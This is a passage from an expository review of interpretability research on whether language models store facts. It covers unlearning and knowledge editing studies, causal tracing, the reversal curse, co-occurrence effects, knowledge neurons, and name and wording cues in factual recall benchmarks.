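If an edit overrides a fact without removing it, the old association should still be in the weights, and further training might bring it back. Research on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular information from a trained model, provides a way to test this.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared ways of choosing which components to edit in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset linked 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. To find the layers that likely look up an athlete's sport, they trained probes to predict the sport and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. They then trained only those layers to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport. For comparison, they trained components selected by causal tracing, random components, or the whole model.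 The selected sets of components had the same number of trainable parameters.

Edits to the lookup layers held up best when the question became multiple-choice. The model chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after these edits than after edits by the other methods. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the old information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

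Probes also recovered almost all the true sports from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing. We would expect this if those edits had changed how the model used the stored information but not the information itself. Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing tends to select components that extract the answer, because it ranks components by their effect on the output. Editing those components can change the output while leaving the earlier lookup intact.

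The probe results favour the lookup layers partly because the researchers used probes for the same property to select those layers. The multiple-choice and retraining tests avoid this problem. On CounterFact, the researchers selected lookup layers by their effect on the extraction components, and edits to those layers again held up best in the multiple-choice test. The retraining test was uninformative there because the models recovered hardly any facts, whichever components the researchers had edited.

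Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, obtained a seemingly opposite result. They first repeated the usual comparison and found that unlearning worked better at random places than at places selected by three existing methods. Those methods might have chosen the wrong places, so to rule this out, Lee and colleagues controlled where the models stored the information.

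Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, updating all the weights. They then trained each model on the remaining 10%, allowing only a random tenth of its value vectors to change. Each value vector is the part of an MLP layer's second matrix that is multiplied by one of the layer's intermediate numbers. Everything the model learned about the authors in this second stage therefore had to be in the vectors that changed, although the model still needed its other weights to produce the answers.

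Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the information by changing either those vectors or a random set of the same size elsewhere. They used four unlearning methods and compared how well each balanced forgetting the chosen authors with remembering the others. Targeting the right location gave no reliable advantage, and all the p-values were above 0.3. With one method on Llama, for example, the average score (higher is better) was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 elsewhere.

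With only five random seeds, the test could have missed a small advantage for changing the vectors that stored the information. Still, the researchers knew where the information was, and they could suppress it about as well by changing other vectors. They also trained the MLP outputs to match those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Changing the other vectors reproduced those outputs about as closely as changing the ones that stored the information.

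Lee and colleagues tested whether the models had stopped giving the information, but not whether further training would bring it back. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested both. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, so that text about one group could update only that group's weights.

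They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups. To see whether a method changed the right weights, they calculated the chance that it would score a random weight from the correct set higher than a random weight from outside it. A result of 0.5 would be no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method that knew the correct weights scored 0.915.

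Boglioni and colleagues next retrained the models to answer questions about other people, then asked up to 200 times about each person the models were supposed to have forgotten. For email addresses, the oracle leaked addresses for the fewest people. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method resisted the attack just as well as the oracle. An otherwise leaky method revealed no phone numbers in the larger model.

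This is some evidence that targeting the right weights makes forgetting last longer. But the oracle also used a different training objective from the existing methods, so location may not explain all of its advantage. The researchers had spread the information at random over attention and MLP weights, which may be quite unlike how ordinary training stores a fact. One of the existing methods, AlphaEdit, changes only certain MLP layers, as ROME does, so it could not have reached all the information.

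These three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues found that one can stop a model from giving an answer without changing the weights that hold it. Guo and colleagues, and Boglioni and colleagues, found that changing those weights often makes the answer harder to recover. Where one edits can therefore matter for removing a fact even when it matters little for changing the answer. These results don't support using causal tracing to choose where to edit, since edits guided by it did badly in Guo and colleagues' retraining test.

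### What can editing show about storage?

Tracing suggests that GPT-J stores the Space Needle's location around layer 6, but editing layer 17 changes the answer just as well. Someone might use this mismatch to argue against stored facts, reasoning that an edit works best where the model stores the fact, so GPT-J can't have stored it around layer 6.

The last step wrongly assumes that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, changing a different set of weights suppressed the information about as well as changing the set that held it. An edit can override a stored fact or use a route that had no part in the original answer, so a successful edit at layer 17 is compatible with storage at layer 6, at layer 17, or across both.

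The same assumption is behind the more common argument that a successful edit at layer 6 shows that the model stored the fact there. The mismatch does undermine this argument. Hase and colleagues cite a dozen studies, including Meng and colleagues', that checked a proposed location by intervening there. Meng and colleagues compared ROME's average success across layers, which is a better test than editing one layer alone, but it can't establish where GPT-2 XL stores individual facts.

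Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing is used to find the states that carry information about the fact while the model processes a prompt, and editing is used to find places where changing the weights will alter the answer. Neither shows, without further argument, which weights hold the fact. The evidence from freezing the MLP layers and from attention knockout doesn't rely on editing, so the mismatch doesn't make it stronger or weaker.

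A model can store a fact even if researchers fail to find a single location for it. An association between Lindgren, her birthplace and Sweden could be spread over five layers and still be something the model learned about her in particular. Hochman and colleagues reject the view that specific MLP layers each store particular facts, but they still describe the knowledge as stored across the model's weights.

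A successful edit also shows little about how the model produced its original answer. ROME could make the model answer "Denmark" for Lindgren's birthplace whether the model had stored her birthplace or had guessed it from the look of her name.

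## Is what the weights store a fact or an association between words?

A model's weights might make "Seattle" more probable whenever "Space Needle" has appeared in the text, without storing the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. That association would be enough to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", but it would also favour "Seattle" after "The Space Needle was designed by". Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads that behave like this, promoting the same attribute whatever the question.

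Associations between words can also produce wrong answers. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) cites earlier findings that models may name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" often occurs with "Canada".

If a model has stored the Space Needle's location as a fact, it should give the same answer when the question is reworded. It should also be able to use the fact in the other direction, from Seattle to the tower, and to answer questions that follow from it, such as which country the tower is in. Rewording is the easiest of these tests to pass, since most rewordings still contain "Space Needle" and some hint that a place should follow. The other two are harder, but a model can fail them for reasons that have little to do with how it stored the fact.

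### Learning which words go together

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20 pairs of facts about places that don't exist, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of training texts stated each fact directly in ten wordings, and the other only implied it. With real names, an implicit text might say that London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green. "Paris" occurs with "France" no more often in this text than "London" or "Rome" does, so a model can't find the capital by learning which words occur together.

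They then compared the probability of the right city with that of another city, and with its own probability after the word "not":

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{another city} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}$$

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

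Suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.90 and another city 0.01 in the plain sentence, and gives "Copperton" 0.85 when "is" becomes "is not" (these figures are invented). The comparison ratio is 90, which is consistent with a stored fact, but the negation ratio is only about 1.06. The model would be responding to the words "Andoria" and "capital" regardless of what the sentence says about them. Models trained on the direct statements showed this pattern, while those trained on the implicit texts had high values for both ratios, so the first group's low negation ratio isn't explained just by a failure to handle the word "not".

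The two kinds of training also led to different results on questions. These are the percentages that Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, answered correctly:

| Question | Trained on direct statements | Trained on implicit texts |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
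| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

This experiment tests what a model learns from training text, without any model editing. It shows that a model can answer simple questions perfectly and still use the same information poorly elsewhere. The 65.0% accuracy in comparing two animals is not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

However, the models learned these facts through brief fine-tuning on a few repetitive sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may learn common facts better in their original training because the training text states them in many different ways. The Space Needle's location is such a fact. An obscure author's birthplace is more like the capital of Andoria, since it may appear in only a few similar sentences.

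Zhang and colleagues reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values, layer by layer, to find out where the new information was. After training on direct statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions on the lowest third of layers. After training on implicit texts, accuracy on both kinds of question depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that middle layers encode co-occurrence and lower layers encode facts.

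Meng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use "middle layers" for different parts of the network, and in different models. In Meng and colleagues' study, the strongest early effect in GPT-2 XL was at layer 15 of 48, which is within the lowest third, so the shared term doesn't imply that causal tracing detected co-occurrence. Zhang and colleagues also cite successful edits to lower layers as evidence that facts are stored there, but an edit can succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

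### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people. Some put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and some put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each kind had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions, using wordings that were not in the training text.

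| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model could recognise a reworded question about Hawthorne's composition, so it had learned more than a fixed string of words. But it did no better than chance when asked in reverse. Given the description, a model that had learned the name first didn't assign the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training set. None of the 12 statistical tests, on models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, found a difference between the two probabilities.

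Berglund and colleagues tried to help the models learn the reverse of each statement by including other people whose facts appeared in both orders, and by using a larger dataset. Neither worked. Yet when the prompt contained the statement, almost every model reversed it with 100% accuracy, so the models could make the inference even though training on the statement had not taught them its reverse.

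The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. These facts came from GPT-4's original training, but Berglund and colleagues call the evidence tentative because they didn't know what its training text contained and it may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama 1 models without such safety training showed the same asymmetry.

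Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. That training step doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B. This explanation fits the account of recall in which MLP layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. A question that starts from the composition gives those layers a different input, and the model may have stored nothing about Hawthorne under that input.

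Reversing a statement is a fair test of whether a model has stored a fact only if the reversed question has a definite answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid inverse of the original statement. "Who was born in Sweden?" has millions of correct answers, so a model that doesn't reply "Astrid Lindgren" may still have stored her birthplace. Asking which composer wrote a particular piece is a much better test.

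People also recall some things better in one direction. Most can recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite experiments in which backward recall is harder. In one, from 1995, changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests the two may use different processes. Someone might be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, and we would not usually conclude that this person had never stored the fact.

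This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one-way recall alone rules out a stored fact, but the human and model cases still differ. The human experiments mostly concern sequences, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a model giving the right name about the same probability as a random one. A person who can't recall the name of Pfeiffer's son would probably find "Tom Cruise" more plausible than a random actor's name.

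The reversal curse counts against the idea that a model keeps one record of each fact and can retrieve it starting from either the subject or the object. Changing how models are trained can reduce the failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and the models did much better on reversal tasks. They argue that ordinary training doesn't solve the problem even with trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare.

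But a model that can recall a fact in both directions may have learned two associations instead of one more general fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts through training of this kind. Their probes and comparisons of internal states suggest that the models store the two directions as separate entries. Reversal also worked only if training had explicitly made the model predict the name at the other end.

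### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits also run in one direction. Editing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which requires a second edit. This is almost inevitable with ROME, because a prompt that starts from Seattle doesn't produce the edited key. The result is therefore evidence of what the edit inserted, but not of whether the original memory also ran in one direction.

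Suppose an edit really did give a model the belief that the Space Needle stands in Paris. Several other answers should then change, and many should not:

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | United States | France |
| Which river runs through the Space Needle's city? | Duwamish | Seine |
| Where is the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Seattle | Paris |
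| Is the Space Needle one of Seattle's landmarks? | Yes | No |
| When did the Space Needle open? | 1962 | 1962 |
| Where is Pike Place Market? | Seattle | Seattle |
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Paris |

Some questions about a changed fact have no clear answer. If workers moved the Space Needle to Paris last year, the 1962 World's Fair still took place in Seattle, but if the tower had always been in Paris, perhaps the fair was there too. A sound test has to leave such questions out.

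Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested edits with questions of this kind in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their edits covered 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had passed a knowledge check beforehand. The results therefore measure how well successful edits spread to related answers.

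In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored an average of 26.5% on questions whose answers follow logically from an edit, like the one about the country. It scored 37.9% when the model had to combine the edit with a fact about the new object, like the river in Paris, and 37.7% when the question referred to the edited subject through another one, like the World's Fair. The model also kept the right answer to only 37.6% of questions about other properties of the subject, such as the year it opened, which the edit should not have changed. But accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting when the question used another name for the subject.

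The models might have failed because they couldn't work out the consequences of the new fact. To check this, Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This method scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX. The models could often draw the right conclusions from a fact in the prompt, so much of the problem lay in the edit. ROME's search for a new vector doesn't ensure that later layers can use that vector to look up the river that runs through Paris.

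The experiment doesn't show that the original memory of Seattle was as isolated as the edit. Unedited models had correctly answered questions about related facts, but they may have worked out the answers from the tower's location or learned directly from text that the Space Needle is in the United States. If they learned the country directly, it could survive an edit to the city even if the city had originally been stored as a fact in every sense. Most of the failures also don't look like old answers surviving. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the old answer in 27%, declined to answer in 31%, and produced a wrong or unrelated answer in 42%. The edits seem to have disrupted other knowledge in the model as well as failing to carry over to related facts.

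### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed that a few "knowledge neurons" store each fact. They identified two to five for each fact by estimating how much each neuron's activation affects the probability of the answer. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to the broader view that models recall facts from their MLP weights, so its critique also covers Meng and colleagues' work.

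"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" applies Dai and colleagues' method to grammar instead of facts. It searches BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, for neurons that affect the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". The method identified one neuron for 100% of the word pairs with a plural determiner, and another for 93% of those with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several". The two neurons were about as localized as those the method finds for facts, and were in the same layers.

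Finding a few influential neurons is therefore not a sign that a model has stored a fact. The plural neuron reflects a general pattern in language. It also affected "scattered", which can describe singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural ones, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together and not just a rule of grammar. Setting such neurons to zero changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural, so they influence the answer but rarely determine it.

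Niu and colleagues' BERT experiments concern what the model learned in its original training. Their tests of meaning instead used ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The edits succeeded on 96% to 100% of the targeted prompts, but did much worse when the prompt reversed the relation or used a synonym. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still a dentist for "tooth pain". After another, it named Rome as the capital of Canada, yet completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

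Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their examples support this for what ROME inserted, but suggest the opposite for what the model had stored before. Before editing, GPT-2 XL named Ottawa as Canada's capital and also correctly completed the reverse sentence, which began with Ottawa. It recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and even "odontalgia". These original answers stayed correct when the direction or vocabulary changed, while the edited ones did not. However, a few examples can't show how often the model's original memories would hold up this way, and the model may have learned each wording separately.

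Another objection to knowledge neurons is that they may depend on the question. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) argues that the assumption of fixed locations for facts is a simplified case of "query localization", the assumption that the neurons involved depend on the query. If so, two wordings of a question about the Space Needle could draw on different neurons. It would then be hard to call any one group of neurons the fact's location, though the model could still have learned something about the tower that both groups express.

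### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Most of these tests require the model to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can first produce "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and then use "Seattle" from its own text to look up the river, so it doesn't have to find both facts before writing its first word. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that prompting models to reason in steps helps with this kind of question, but it still lists the reversal curse among the models' fundamental failures.

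*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) tested models trained to reason before answering questions about facts they had learned in fine-tuning. Reasoning helped most with questions that required several facts. It helped somewhat on Berglund and colleagues' reversal data, but the models still did worse than when the prompt contained the fact. The paper calls strict reversal from memory "a persistent challenge".

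In a successful case, the model recalled the description that went with a name and checked whether it matched the one in the question, using the forward association to make up for the missing reverse one. This is easier with a few dozen invented people than with everyone in a model's training data, because the model has to produce the right name before it can check it. A person trying to work out who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is might similarly go through famous actors until one fits.

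Failures without reasoning are thus weak evidence that a model lacks a stored fact. The model may have learned where the Space Needle is but be unable to use that information quickly enough to name the river in its first word. Even when the model succeeds with reasoning and correctly writes "Seattle" as its first step, we still need to know whether it recalled the location or guessed it.

A search found no reversal tests on the frontier models of 2026. Testing these models on facts about famous people would show little, because their training text may well contain those facts in both orders. Tests with invented facts avoid this problem, but only someone who can train the model can run them.

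## Can a right answer come from the name or the wording instead?

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. BERT correctly answered "French" for Jean Marais, but gave "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez, "English" for Annick Alane and "Albanian" for Orane Demazis. The four wrong answers make the correct one look more like a guess from the name Jean than a stored fact.

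BERT's good scores on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), raised hopes that language models could replace databases of facts. To find out how much names had helped BERT, Poerner and colleagues removed the questions it could have guessed from a name. They first dropped those whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then had BERT complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language", using each person's first name and surname in turn. If the right answer was among BERT's top three for either name, they dropped the question. This removed more than half of the questions about people's nationality and native language.

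The smaller of the two BERT models Poerner and colleagues tested answered 29.2% of the original questions correctly, 22.3% of those left after the first step and 20.2% of those left after both. When they replaced each name with a vector trained on Wikipedia to represent that particular person or thing, the model's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the larger drop did not happen simply because the remaining questions were harder.

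Most of the drop in BERT's score came from removing questions whose answer is contained in the subject's name. Removing questions whose answer could be guessed from a person's name lowered the score by only another 2.1 points, but this second filter affected just a few of the more than 40 relations over which the score is averaged. The filter shows that BERT could have used a name, not that it did, because BERT may also have learned Marais's native language as a fact.

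### Answers from the wording

The words around the subject can also supply an answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a new set of questions that uses the same 41 relations as LAMA but makes every answer to a given kind of question equally common. The five most common answers to each kind of question cover, on average, 48% of the questions in LAMA and 8% in the new set.

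BERT's own answers hardly became more varied, although they should have if it had looked up each fact. Its five most common answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on the new set, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, so that BERT had to complete a sentence like "Steve Jobs was born in" without the name. For more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers without the subject had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was included.

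BERT could score well with a prompt that described a different fact from the one being tested. When tested on where people had worked, it was right 11.0% of the time after "used to work in" and 40.3% of the time after "was born in". The cities it tends to produce after "was born in" happened to match the dataset's answers more closely.

BERT must still have used something about the subject, which could be a stored fact or the look of the name. Always giving the most common answer to each kind of question would score 22.0% on LAMA, not far below BERT. On the balanced set, that strategy would score only 1.7%, and BERT scored about ten times that. Cao and colleagues call BERT's behavior "guided guessing", in which the wording suggests a range of answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

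Putting ten completed examples before each question raised BERT's accuracy on LAMA to 36.2%. But among answers of the right type, the correct one rose in rank for 33% of questions and fell for 31%. The examples seem to have shown BERT what type of answer to give without helping it choose the correct answer within that type.

### Name cues in newer models

Language models newer and larger than BERT can infer nationality from a name better than older methods can. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), the best approach with a large language model scored 0.776 at choosing among 99 nationalities, and most of its wrong choices were in the right region. The researchers asked for a nationality directly, so the result shows that such models can use a name as a cue, but not that they do so when answering other questions.

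In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) told Mistral-7B that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. The model replied that Li Wei is a Chinese name and that neither person lives in Russia, so it went by the name despite what it had been told. This is a single exchange, but several of the 14 models they tested did badly on questions that paired names with unexpected countries.

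A test of GPT-4o gave less worrying results. *NameBERT* (2026) asked it 1,041 questions whose answers were people's names, and it answered about a third correctly. Its wrong answers had roughly the same mix of nationalities as the right ones, so it was not generally replacing Japanese names with English ones, for instance. However, these questions ask for a name instead of starting from one. A model could also get the mix right by relying on cues, such as giving a plausible Japanese name when a question is about Japan.

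Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 for a broader kind of association. They measured how often the people and things in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When they appeared together more often, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts, even when the answers were wrong. But appearing together often also gives a model more chances to learn a fact, so this measure doesn't separate memory from association. None of these studies repeats Poerner and colleagues' test on a current model.

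### Sorting answers into four types

Saynova and colleagues tried to separate individual cases of recall from cases that only look like recall, and then to see whether these cases differ inside the model. They used GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Their method, PRISM, applies three criteria.

The first question is whether the model is completing a fact. The prompt must contain a subject and a relation, and the prediction must be of the right type, such as a place after "was born in".

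The second is confidence, which they measure by rewording the prompt. They count a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appears for only one.

The third is whether the model could have relied on a surface cue. They use three filters for this:

- **Overlap:** the prediction matches part of the subject's name.
- **Name:** the prediction is among the model's top ten completions of a sentence saying that the name is common in a certain city or country.
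- **Wording:** the prediction is among the top ten when "he", "she", "it" or a similar generic word replaces the subject.

They use the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a threshold of 1,000, as a rough measure of whether the model has memorized a fact. Earlier research had found that models tend to know more about subjects with more page views.

Saynova and colleagues did not try to classify every prediction. They looked for clear examples of each type:

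| Type | How they selected it | Prompt | GPT-2 XL's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real, popular subject; correct and confident; no cue found | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore |
| Heuristic answer | Invented subject; confident; one kind of cue found | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of | Japan |
| Guess | Real, little-known subject; prediction appears for one wording only | Joseph Clay was originally from | Ohio |
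| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence that doesn't ask for a fact | Nara also enjoyed success in | the |

A guess may be wrong. Joseph Clay was from Philadelphia. A heuristic answer about Hirashima Hideyoshi can't be right or wrong in the usual sense, because no such person exists. Only the exact recall group consists entirely of correct answers.

### How much of CounterFact is recall?

Saynova and colleagues also applied their filters to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier work had treated as examples of recall. They found a cue in 510 of them. The wording was the cue in 335, the name in 155, and both in 20. Separately, they found 365 prompts whose subjects had so few page views that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact.

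These two groups overlap, so adding them together would count some prompts twice. The paper's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Cue found | No cue found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 page views | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| More than 1,000 page views | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| No page-view figure | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

At least one warning sign applies to 703 prompts, or 58%. Another 478, about 40%, pass both checks. Neither figure measures how often GPT-2 XL recalled the answer. For the 338 prompts with a popular subject and a cue, the model might have used a stored fact, the cue, or both. Some of the 478 may be lucky guesses, which Saynova and colleagues couldn't detect because this set has only one wording per fact.

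Telling names were very common. Of the 205 prompts about people for which they could check the name, 175 had a name cue, which is 85%. (The paper gives the figure as 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Adding noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, revealed some of the wording cues. For 22 prompts, the noise made the right answer more likely, and 18 of those had a wording cue. For another 37, it lowered the answer's probability by less than 40%. One of these said that someone "professionally plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" is almost the only possible next word. Across all the prompts, noise tended to have less effect when the wording was a cue (rank correlation −0.41). Another fault was that eight prompts contained the word "not", so the supposedly correct answer made the sentence false.

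### Tracing each type separately

Saynova and colleagues ran causal traces on 1,000 predictions of each type. They also used attention knockout, in windows of nine layers, to cut the final position off from the subject or from the other words. The percentages below are the approximate largest falls in the prediction's probability in GPT-2 XL:

| Type | States with large effects in causal tracing | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
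|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLP layers at the last subject token | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Heuristic answer | No decisive position | Little or none | 20% |
| Guess | Late layers at the last token | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers at the last token | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall produced the clear peak in the middle layers that Meng and colleagues had found. It also had a much smaller effect at the last token than guesses and ordinary text did. The Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

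Saynova and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that middle MLP layers recall facts, since the peak disappears when there is no fact to recall. They suggest that late MLP layers at the last token produce heuristic answers. For guesses, they think these late layers use information about both the relation and the subject to raise an answer's probability. The model seemed to extract the guessed answer earlier, but did not rank it among its top three.

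The results for heuristic answers are odd, though. When Saynova and colleagues examined name cues separately, preventing the final position from attending to the subject's name lowered the answer's probability only slightly. If GPT-2 XL says "Japan" because Hirashima Hideyoshi looks Japanese, this should make "Japan" much less likely. With wording cues, the same block raised the answer's probability.

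Their explanation is that the model has learned nothing about an invented subject, so it can extract little from the name. That fits answers based on the wording, but it doesn't fit those based on the name, because the model must have extracted something from the name to produce them. Earlier attention may already have copied the nationality to the words after the name, so that blocking the direct route made little difference. The name filter may also have mislabelled some cases, because it only requires a country to be in the model's top ten for the name. A common country could be there even when the answer came mostly from the wording. Saynova and colleagues say that these small effects need a deeper analysis.

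### A peak from a minority

Saynova and colleagues then traced a mixture of 330 exact recall cases, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average again peaked in the middle layers at the last subject token, although 67% of the cases were of types that don't show this peak clearly on their own.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a third of the cases are exact recall, and restoring a middle-layer state recovers 60% of the lost probability in those cases and 10% in the others. Restoring a state elsewhere recovers 10% in every case. The average for the middle-layer state is then 0.33 × 60% + 0.67 × 10% = 26.5%, well above the 10% elsewhere, even though two thirds of the cases contribute nothing to the difference.

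Averages of raw probabilities can be even more misleading. Suppose noise lowers the answer's probability by 50 percentage points in exact recall cases and by 5 in the others. With the same recovery rates, restoring the middle-layer state brings back 30 points in each exact recall case and 0.5 points in each of the others. Exact recall cases would then account for about 97% of the average effect. Saynova and colleagues avoided most of this problem by dividing each effect by the probability lost to noise, as Hase and colleagues had done. With this adjustment, the peak for the mixture was weaker.

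Meng and colleagues' average therefore can't show whether most of their prompts involved recall. Saynova and colleagues say that reproducing the pattern with a mixture doesn't prove that the earlier results came from one.

### Identifying the type from a trace

To test whether the four types leave different traces, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network, with one layer of 50 neurons, to tell them apart. Its inputs were the tracing effects at the first and last subject tokens and at the last token of the prompt. It identified the type correctly in 72% to 78% of new cases, depending on the language model, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

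For GPT-2 XL, the network was best at recognising ordinary text, identifying 227 of 250 cases, compared with 184 heuristic answers, 180 cases of exact recall and 138 guesses. Its accuracy on the three types that involve facts was about 67%. When it labelled a case as exact recall, it was right 80% of the time.

This accuracy may not carry over to new facts. GPT-2 XL's exact recall group has 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts, because each fact appears in several wordings. The researchers used 1,000 of those prompts to train and test the network. Unless they put all the wordings of each fact in either the training set or the test set, many of the test facts also appeared in training. The 1,000 exact recall traces therefore come from at most 191 independent facts.

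### Do the groups isolate recall?

The exact recall and heuristic groups differ in more than the presence of a stored fact. Leaving guesses aside, PRISM fills only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Cue found | No cue found |
|---|---|---|
| Real, popular subject | Left out | Exact recall |
| Invented subject | Heuristic answer | Left out |

Inventing the subjects guarantees that the model hasn't stored a fact about them, but it also makes their names unfamiliar. Half of the invented people's names, such as Balo Windhair, came from a name generator for Dungeons & Dragons characters. The model has probably seen a popular subject's name many times, so the peak at the last subject token could reflect recognition of the name, whether or not the model then recalls the requested fact. Tracing wrong answers about popular subjects would be one way to check. The same peak in those traces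 would suggest familiarity with the subject rather than a correct memory.

The groups also differ in confidence. Exact recall cases must hold up across at least five wordings, while guesses appear for only one. The main results use the most probable predictions in each group. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability predictions, the last token had larger effects. They acknowledge that this could reflect a flaw in their measure of confidence or a real difference in how models behave when an answer's probability is low. They had suggested that a strong effect at the last token might signal a lack of exact recall, but it may partly signal low confidence. Comparing recall and heuristic answers with the same probability would help separate the effect of recall from that of confidence.

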